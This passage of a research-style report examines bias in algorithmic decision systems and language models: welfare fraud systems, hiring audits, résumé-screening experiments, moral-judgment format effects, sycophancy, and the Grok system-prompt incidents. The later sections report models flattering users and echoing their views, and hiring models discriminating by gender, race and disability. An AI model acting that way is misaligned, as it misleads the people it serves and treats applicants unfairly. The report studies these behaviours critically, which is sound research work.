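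A wider parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), places much of the blame outside the software. It concludes that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes, so people who made small errors faced large repayments and higher fines. Politicians and journalists had pushed for a tough approach, and agencies had a financial incentive to find fraud because they counted recovered money as a return on enforcement. The courts also failed to protect the affected families.

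The model was officially meant to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face large bills later. Because the system treated mistakes as fraud, being selected for a check became much more dangerous. This fits Toyama's thesis that technology magnifies what institutions already intend. But no published comparison shows how foreign parents would have fared under the same policy without the model, so the inquiry is stronger evidence about the whole system than about the algorithm.

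### Automated accusations in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Innocent people received penalties of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), and the state's Auditor General found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

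A review of fraud cases decided by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's computer found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It later reviewed cases in which the computer had identified possible fraud but staff had played some part, and it reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 (47.5%), according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

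In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits. Averaged over all 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person appears to have kept earning while on benefits and not reported it. Averaging is accurate only if pay is steady throughout the quarter, which is unlikely for people who have just lost their jobs.

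Cases with staff involvement had a lower error rate, which suggests that people caught some mistakes, but staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. Nearly half of the findings in those cases were still wrong. Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to find fraud and to operate without human oversight. It reports that MiDAS wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, and that the state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action.

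These figures show that an inaccurate system turned a bad assumption into accusations on a large scale. They don't show bias between groups, because none of them compares errors by race, sex or age. The state clearly intended to pursue fraud, but it would be speculation to say it intended to harm a particular group.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission claimed that a tutoring company's recruitment software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. If the claim is true, the software was following a discriminatory instruction, which requires no biased data. It would have applied the employer's preference more consistently than recruiters who might make exceptions.

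### What New York's audits measure and miss

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. It forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

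*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the audits compare outcomes only by race and gender. Such audits would not have tested the tutoring company's alleged age limits. They also don't test whether a tool predicts job performance, or whether the same people are rejected by every employer that uses it.

An audit can miss a disparity even for race. The city's guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge that data. An audit of pymetrics that merged the data would have found ratios above 0.8 and missed the 82 positions with adverse impact on black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position.

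Employers also have some discretion over whether the law covers their tools, so an employer that has not published an audit has not necessarily broken the law. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

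### Algorithms compared with people

An audit of an algorithm alone can't show whether replacing it with people would be fairer. In the experiment with invented résumés, Kline and colleagues found that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively black names for 7% of positions. This figure measures something different from the 10.6% for pymetrics. It comes from employers' replies to equally qualified invented applicants for entry-level jobs, while the pymetrics figure comes from recommendations about real people whose qualifications may have differed.

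US mortgage lenders that used algorithms charged Latino and black borrowers more than other borrowers, but the disparity was about 40% smaller than at lenders that dealt with customers face to face. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) found this in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a study of home loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two companies guarantee the loans against default and set a standard price for the risk, so credit risk gives a lender little reason to charge similar borrowers different rates. Lenders nevertheless charged Latino and black borrowers 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more than other borrowers on loans to buy a home, and 3.6 basis points more on refinancing.

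The lending algorithms were biased relative to a baseline of equal prices, but less biased than face-to-face lending. Some of the difference between the two kinds of lending may be due to the customers, because people who apply online may find it easier to compare offers, and the study did not assign borrowers to lenders at random.

In hiring, people usually make the final decision after seeing an algorithm's recommendation, and the evidence on how the recommendations affect those decisions is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which following an algorithm's advice led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and another in which people guided by an algorithm discriminated more than people deciding alone.

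## Do language models and image generators amplify social bias?

Each system in the previous section did one narrow job, such as choosing whom to investigate. A general-purpose language model can write a résumé, score it and suggest a salary, though its developer never picked a target variable for any of these tasks. Its training has two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it by human writers. In preference training, which researchers often call alignment, the developer trains it further on selected examples and human ratings so that its answers suit its users. Either stage could pass on, amplify or reduce the stereotypes in the text.

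Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, describe AI bias as "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". They argue that models exaggerate the biases of their training data and of the people who produced it, that models also form biases found in neither, and that many biases grow from one generation of models to the next. They therefore reject the common defence that models only reflect their training data, so cleaner data would solve the problem. The paper is a commentary without experiments of its own, so the strength of its argument depends on the studies it cites.

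### The studies behind the claim

The commentary cites five studies for the claim of exaggeration. Two concern human reasoning in general. One of these found humanlike cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o, and the other found amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. They may show that a model can exaggerate a human tendency, but neither examines how different groups are treated. A third study concerns judgements of character from faces. The other two, on dialect and generated pictures, directly concern social groups.

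Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues' summary, several widely used models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models described them in positive terms. The stereotypes behind the models' judgements were more negative than any that people willingly express today.

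This is strong evidence of bias but weaker evidence of amplification, because it compares a model's indirect judgements with what people say openly. People also hide prejudices or don't notice them. A closer test would give people the same two versions of a text and ask them for the same verdicts.

On image generators, the commentary cites Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2023), who concluded that image generation "amplifies demographic stereotypes at large scale". An image generator can overstate the share of men in an occupation and still match its training images. Seshadri and colleagues found this to be largely true of Stable Diffusion.

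A 2025 *Nature* study of age and gender by Guilbeault and colleagues raises a similar problem. According to Stanford (2025), ChatGPT portrayed hypothetical women as younger and less experienced than men when it wrote their résumés, and gave older men higher ratings, even when it started from the same information. Stanford also describes language models as amplifying stereotypes that are pervasive in online images and videos. The résumé result by itself shows only a difference between men and women. To show amplification, one would have to compare that difference with the one in the training material, or in résumés that people write from the same facts.

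The evidence that language models develop entirely new biases has a better baseline. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago had models play a hiring game that people had played before. Players assign candidates to jobs and learn after each decision whether the hire succeeded. The candidates belong to four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all are equally likely to succeed in any job.

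Suppose each hire has an 80% chance of success and a player's first Tufa doctor fails. If the player never hires another, they will never learn that the failure was bad luck. Human players formed biases this way and kept them after the game, but the models were more prone to do so. The models can't have copied this prejudice from their training data, because the groups did not exist. The result also fits poorly with Toyama's thesis that technology magnifies what people already intend. Strictly speaking, though, the models created a bias here rather than amplifying one.

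### Overt and covert bias

The dialect results depend on the distinction between overt and covert bias. Overt bias appears when someone names a group or asks about it directly, while covert bias appears when the group is only implied, for example by a way of speaking. People's names fall somewhere in between, because a model may easily recognise the race or gender a name suggests.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out that a model will usually reject the question of whether it prefers thin people to fat people, or white people to black people, but that tests that don't name the category still find bias. Among other work, they cite *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). Psychologists have long observed the same gap in people, many of whom reject prejudice when asked but still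 show it on indirect tests.

Preference training could produce a gap between overt and covert bias. Because human raters judge its answers, a model can learn to give unbiased ones while keeping the association that drives its other decisions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that preference training reduces overt bias but has no apparent effect on covert bias, which still grows as models get larger. If so, a developer who checks only overt bias will see steady improvement and miss the covert bias.

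Researchers need to measure covert bias in the same model before and after the training to find out whether the training removes a bias or hides it. Outsiders rarely get the earlier versions of commercial models, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to release them to auditors. Some open models are available in both versions. One large study has compared them, but it stated each candidate's group explicitly, so it did not test for covert bias.

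### Before and after preference training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 20 preference-trained models and 9 models that had only been pre-trained. For each of 177 US occupations, they invented 100 candidates and made eight versions of each, one for each combination of male or female, black or white, and disabled or not. A standard block on the résumé stated these traits. Each model then made 70,800 choices between pairs of candidates.

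The two candidates in a pair also differed in education, skills and experience, so the researchers could estimate how much weight a model gave to everything at once:

$$\ln\frac{P_i}{P_j} = \sum_g w_g\,(g_i-g_j) + \sum_q v_q\,(q_i-q_j) + u\,(o_i-o_j)$$

$P_i$ is the chance that the model picks candidate *i* over candidate *j*. The brackets on the right contain the differences between the two candidates in group membership (*g*), qualifications (*q*) and the order in which their résumés appeared (*o*), and *w*, *v* and *u* are the weights on those differences. The weight on being a woman was 0.119 in the preference-trained models. If a man and a woman have equal qualifications, the odds that a model picks the woman are therefore $e^{0.119}$, or 1.13, so it picks her about 53 times in 100. It would pick a black candidate over an equally qualified white one about 52 times in 100, and a disabled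 candidate over one without a disability about 48 times in 100.

Every preference-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured black candidates. Disability helped candidates in some models and hurt them in others. Across ten matched pairs of models, each the same network before and after preference training, the training made the advantages of women and black candidates about five times as large and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large.

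Part of the amplification in those multiples arises because models that used to choose almost at random now respond to the information they are given about candidates. Before preference training, their choices had almost nothing to do with qualifications. Afterwards, the weights on qualifications were roughly 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to the weight on a better qualification, the advantages of women and black candidates grew somewhat, and the disability penalty shrank. The absolute disability penalty did grow, however, and a rejected disabled applicant will care more about that.

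The general favour did not fully extend to candidates without any work history. Preference training led models to treat a lack of work history as a worse sign for women, black candidates and disabled candidates than for others. Wang and colleagues compare this to human employers who rely on low expectations of a group when information is missing.

The study attributes the different treatment of disability to the training examples. Only one family of models in the study, Olmo 3, has fully public training data. Among its 110,295 examples on safety, 4.6% mention disability, 5.8% mention gender and 5.1% mention race. The gap is wider among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, which are 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on a comparison of three groups in one family of models. Retraining a model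 with more such examples about disability would test it directly.

### Compared with human employers

Wang and colleagues also compared the models with people, using a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications.

| Comparison of equally qualified candidates | Human employers | Preference-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | 4% more often | 13% more often |
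| Black relative to white candidates | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Disabled relative to non-disabled candidates | 41% less often | 6% less often |

Compared with these employers, the models amplify one bias, reverse another and greatly reduce the third. This counts against a general claim that models amplify human bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also argue that models are getting more biased while people have become less biased over the centuries, but Wang and colleagues report no noticeable improvement in racial or disability discrimination over decades of such experiments.

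The sizes in the table are less comparable than they look. An employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one of two. When candidates are nearly equal, a slight preference can decide that choice even if it would not have changed whether either got a callback. The review also covers several countries, whereas the models judged candidates for US jobs. The experiment by Kline and colleagues at large US companies found a racial gap of only about 9%. The models' preference still runs in the opposite direction, but the gap it reverses is much smaller.

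Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, stayed closer to the human experiments by borrowing the method of Kline and colleagues, changing the name on otherwise identical profiles. Each of 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, was given one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. The race comparison used 24,024 pairs of profiles for each model.

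The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave different answers to the two members of a pair in 1,396 cases. Only the white-sounding name got a "yes" in 953 of them, and only the black-sounding name did in 443. The difference of 510 out of 24,024 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-sounding names, compared with 1.6 points among employers in the field experiment. This is probably the clearest case of a language model matching or exceeding a human bias under nearly the same test, at least in percentage points.

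No later model showed a significant gap in favour of white-sounding names. In the selected results below, a plus sign marks a gap that favours white-sounding or male names, and a minus sign marks the reverse.

| Model | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
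| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (no clear gap) | +0.11 (no clear gap) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that successive rounds of preference training moved models from copying the old pattern to favouring black-sounding names, and then towards neutrality. The matched pairs of Wang and colleagues fit the first shift. Evidence for the move towards neutrality depends heavily on OpenAI's models, because several other recent ones still favour black-sounding names. The panel contains only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation. Two of Meta's Llama models from 2024 had race gaps of −3.01 and −0.16 points, so size or training details may matter as much as age.

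At least for names, these results contradict the idea that bias generally intensifies in newer models, but they are consistent with the findings on dialect. Developers know that auditors swap names on résumés, and a model could have learned to handle that cue while still reacting to how someone writes.

### Studies that disagree about direction

Other résumé studies have found that models favour women. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs with equivalent qualifications, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again to control for differences between the CVs. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan that reviews this research, reports that nearly all the models preferred women across 70 professions. It also reports that the *JobFair*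 project found significant bias against men in at least one industry for seven of ten models. *JobFair* used real, anonymised résumés from health care, finance and construction, and the bias hardly changed when the researchers altered the résumés' content.

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi ran more than 40 million simulations with mid-sized open models, using 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal. Most of the models recommended men more often than equally qualified women, particularly for better-paid jobs, eWeek reports.

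An earlier US study, from 2024, tested models that rank résumés by how well they match a job description. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reports that résumés with names common among black people came out ahead less than 10% of the time, and that black men did worst of all. These models don't answer questions in words, so preference training may have affected them less than it has chatbots. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes the discrimination as significant in some of the systems, so others may have done better.

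The Japanese study suggests that the direction may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. Alternatively, the average over all jobs may be the wrong thing to measure.

### A gap near zero on average

*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, examined what happens when AI both writes and judges job applications. Six models each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 US occupations, 35,280 in total. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The researchers randomly varied the gender in the request and kept everything else the same. They then had models score the résumés and recommend salaries. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, had registered the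 design and main outcomes more than two years earlier, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

Bias entered when the résumés were written. Those for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still use the remaining words to identify whether a résumé was for a man or a woman 81% of the time. An employer could not remove this covert bias by hiding applicants' names.

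At the scoring stage, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Both the wording and the stated gender contributed, since models sometimes scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender.

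A shortlist has a cut-off, so small differences in score can change who is selected. In a simulated first round of selection, women applying to the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. An audit that checked only the average would have missed this gap, much as pooling all the pymetrics results hid the disparities in individual jobs.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, calls the models a mirror of the labour market because they penalise women where women are scarce and men where men are scarce. The direction of the bias does follow the workforce, but its size is harder to interpret. When the request stated the applicant's gender, models recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, about $79 on a monthly salary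 of $5,000, and up to about $186 less in occupations with especially large pay gaps. Carrasco Farré notes that this is far below the real pay gap. But the real gap also reflects differences in jobs and careers, while the models were given comparable candidates, for whom the gap should have been zero.

Carrasco Farré also thinks that opposite gaps in different occupations explain why earlier studies disagreed. They probably explain some of the disagreement, since a study of construction and a study of nursing could reach opposite results with the same model. They can't easily explain the findings of Wang and colleagues, whose preference-trained models all favoured women across 177 occupations, and more strongly in better-paid ones. The two experiments differ in several other ways. Wang and colleagues told the model that wrote their résumés to keep the style neutral, and they made the models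 choose between two people. In the PNAS experiment, the résumés kept any stereotypes the models had written into them. An experiment that used the same models and changed one of these features at a time could show which matter.

The results also depended on how gender was signalled. When names were used instead of a direct statement of gender, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the reverse. Other recent work on pay also points to a disadvantage for women. Scripps News' *AI may be shortchanging American women at the negotiating table* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT analysed 86,000 AI responses and found that the same candidate got very different salary advice depending on gender. Wilson's *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* (2026) also reports that models set lower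 salary targets for women.

### From experiments to real use

None of these hiring experiments followed real applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the PNAS study used English and the US labour market, and did not measure lost jobs or wages. The experiments also simplify how people use the models. Gao and colleagues limited the models to one-word replies and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before answering. Wang and colleagues put race, gender and disability in a block near the top of each résumé, which probably made them more noticeable than in an ordinary application.

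Some of these simplifications may exaggerate the problem. In the PNAS study, the résumés for men and women became more alike when the models received fuller details of a candidate's education and experience, which a real applicant would normally supply, but the bias in scoring remained. Other simplifications may understate the problem, because real applications contain dialect, hobbies and career breaks that a simplified experiment leaves out. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that measuring a model's underlying biases requires many kinds of questions, including some that the model may rarely receive in use. A thorough test of bias therefore does not necessarily predict well what an employer's software will do.

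The newest models in these studies date from the spring of 2026, and developers have since released others. An employer's instructions can also change the results, and recruiters may follow a model's recommendations or overrule them. However, Wang and colleagues observe that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of employers, while the patterns they found in models were similar across developers. Wide adoption of such models could therefore add to the algorithmic monoculture in hiring.

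Court cases may eventually provide better evidence. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software virtually all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against black applicants, women and older workers. The claims have not yet been proven. According to Bot Mutiny, more than 15,000 job seekers have joined the part of the case about age, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them.

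## What happens when the bias is in the question or the instructions?

Problem framing continues after training, because a general-purpose model receives a new problem, in words, every time someone uses it. The operator, the company that builds the model into a product, writes standing instructions, called a system prompt, that the model receives before the user's message. The user supplies the rest. If the hiring firm adds a language model to its recruitment software, a manager might type, "Older people struggle with our software, so whom should I interview?" The assumption about age comes from the manager, not from training data.

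When a model acts as an agent, the websites it visits also frame its choices. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) tested how leading models respond to nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented, using a decision task adapted from one designed for people.

In most experiments on wording, "bias" has a wider sense than the one used so far. It covers any systematic lean that the content of a question doesn't justify, whether or not it affects one group more than another.

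### A preference for doing nothing, and for "no"

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite one of these experiments as evidence that models amplify human bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared people with four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 situations. Nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In these, the models chose more altruistically than the people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas in which weighing costs and benefits conflicts with following a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide.

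In the dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a rule. The models thus amplified omission bias, people's tendency to judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than equal harm they allow by doing nothing.

A second study, with 474 people, found omission bias again. It also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

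An example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* helps separate the two tendencies. In one version, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. In another, the call hasn't started and you are sitting with your roommate. You can ask two opposite questions about each situation, and the last three columns below show how three simple rules would answer them.

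| Situation | Question | Always help | Never act | Always say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With your roommate | Do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| With your roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who always wants to help gives different answers to the two questions but reaches the same outcome. If you follow a rule of never acting, your roommate gets help only if you are already there. A model that always says "no" would keep you on the call if you asked the first question and send you to your roommate if you asked the second, even though the situation was the same.

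Cheung and colleagues' third study used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and compared the models with 491 people. Reversing the question changed answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models, according to 404 Media. 404 Media also reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, so a model can look generous because the generous option is the passive one.

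In the fourth study, the researchers looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pre-trained, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan explains that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chatbot use is the likely source, though they compared only one family of models. They also did not measure whether anyone followed the models' advice.

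*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias on a larger set of 218 dilemmas. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. In the first wording, a friend will put it down only if the driver says so, and the question is whether to tell the friend to. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other. Eight models did this in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Within each of three model families, the larger model did so less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% for the small version and 11% for the large one.

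These rates are for dilemmas the researchers selected because a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was about 30% on those dilemmas, but only 12% on the ones they left out. The test also uses only the equivalent of the first and third questions in the table, where never acting and always saying "no" give identical answers. Some of the measured omission bias may therefore be a preference for the word "no".

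### What remains when the answer format changes

Even the preference for "no" has several possible causes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a yes-or-no answer combines a judgment with a word and a place on the page, and any of these may attract a model. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in many forms, for a total of 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, let $p_+$ be how often the model endorses a course of action when "yes" expresses the endorsement, and $p_-$ how often it does so when "no" expresses it. Then

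$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where *z* estimates the model's view of the action and *b* the pull of the answer format. If a model endorses the action 90% of the time in both forms, *z* is 0.8 and *b* is zero. If it endorses the action 20% of the time when that takes a "yes" and 80% when it takes a "no", *z* is zero and *b* is −0.6, so the answers reflect the format and no view at all.

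Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average *b* of −0.91 across the dilemmas when it answered without reasoning first, which is close to the maximum, though it gave fewer usable answers than planned. Huang also swapped the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared, and attributed −0.70 of the −0.91 to the word and −0.21 to its position.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, seemed almost unbiased on the same test, with a *b* of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna leaned strongly (0.42) towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether it asked if Luna approved or if Luna opposed. In the yes-or-no version, a tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have cancelled this out. An auditor who only reversed the questions would have ranked Luna among the best models. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested mostly leaned towards "no", so even the direction of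 the effect has changed between generations.

Longer reasoning before answering reduced these effects but did not reliably remove them. It moved Sonnet 4.5's figure closer to zero by 0.70, but Luna's pull towards affirming was still 0.22 at the highest setting tested.

The effects largely disappeared when the models could answer in their own words. Two other models read each answer and recorded which course of action it chose. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and 97.5% of all answers contained a clear decision. These decisions matched the tested models' numerical ratings of the same actions, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Huang therefore found that the models' judgments were fairly stable even though their yes-or-no answers were not. The experiment was not designed to show whether omission bias also fades in free text.

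The format of a question can undermine other research on models' values. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

The hiring firm may get contradictory advice if it asks "Should we interview this person?" and "Should we reject this person?" In Huang's data, format mattered most when a model was nearly undecided, so borderline applicants would probably be affected most. The effect need not favour any group if everyone gets the same question. But it could if one group has more borderline applicants, or if managers ask about some people in more suspicious terms than others.

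### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of a balanced answer. It can amplify an assumption the user brings to the conversation. For example, a manager who thinks older people struggle with software might ask why, get three reasons, and become more certain of it.

Preference training encourages sycophancy if raters like being told they are right. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, cites a formal demonstration by Shapira and colleagues that such training amplifies sycophancy when endorsing a user's beliefs is correlated with higher rewards.

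OpenAI had to withdraw a model for this reason. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, was released on 25 April 2025 and flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt as an emergency measure, then began to restore the previous version on 28 April. It said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

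*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises research by Cheng and colleagues on advice about personal relationships. The research found that AI systems validate users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

The form of a message has a large effect on how sycophantic the answer is. Dubois and colleagues took 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. They gave 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models grade the answers for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults. Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for statements, beliefs and convictions than for questions. Scores also rose with the user's certainty, and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

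Part of the 24-point difference comes from the comparison itself, because a model can hardly agree too much with someone who has expressed no opinion. The increase in sycophancy as the messages expressed more certainty is better evidence, because all of those messages contained the same claim. GPT-4o was clearly the most sycophantic of the three models.

A biased answer may still leave the user less biased. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 Americans a series of decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger or how to invest some money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of its arguments supported the participant's initial leaning.

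The final choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart without the chat and about 0.81 apart after it. The AI's arguments were slanted towards each user's view, yet users on average moved away from that view, a result that 82% of the experts surveyed had not expected. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its slant. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, 77% of its arguments favoured the user's view and the gap barely narrowed. The added sycophancy therefore did harm only by removing nearly all the benefit of the advice.

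The decisions in this experiment were mostly about money, and few people are deeply attached to their first thoughts about an investment task. Personal conflicts may be different. Conlon and Schwardmann report that *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found people less willing to repair a conflict after using a sycophantic AI than after using one instructed to be the opposite. That comparison doesn't show how either group would have behaved without AI.

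Sycophancy has persisted across models more than the preference for "no" has. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The bias showed no significant trend after 2024, which is evidence against it growing with each generation, but newer models still show it.

### Instructions that reach every user

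Unlike a user's assumption, which affects one conversation, an operator's instruction can affect everyone who uses the product. In 2025 this happened repeatedly with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

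On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company started publishing Grok's prompts and promised to prevent employees from changing them without review.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the language model. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. xAI said the instruction to reflect tone and context led Grok to follow the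 lead of extremist posts when it should have refused. In effect, xAI had instructed Grok to adopt a form of sycophancy, echoing users even when their views were extreme.

Musk publicly promised to fix answers from Grok that he disliked, so not every change was an accident or the work of one employee. The New York Times put the same political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July the answers to more than half of them had moved to the right.

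These incidents most closely fit Toyama's view that technology magnifies human intent. In the May case, a few words from one person altered what a very large audience read, with no change to the training data. Such a bias doesn't depend on how users phrase their questions, so rewording may not help. It can end as soon as the operator deletes the instruction. Outsiders can find it quickly only if they can see the prompt or the results are as conspicuous as Grok's. An instruction that slightly lowered the scores of older job applicants would be much harder to notice.

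### Rewording the task

Better wording might reduce bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for common errors of human judgment and found them in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations, depending on the model. More specific prompts reduced these errors by up to 14.9%, while differences in model size reduced them by up to 39.5%.

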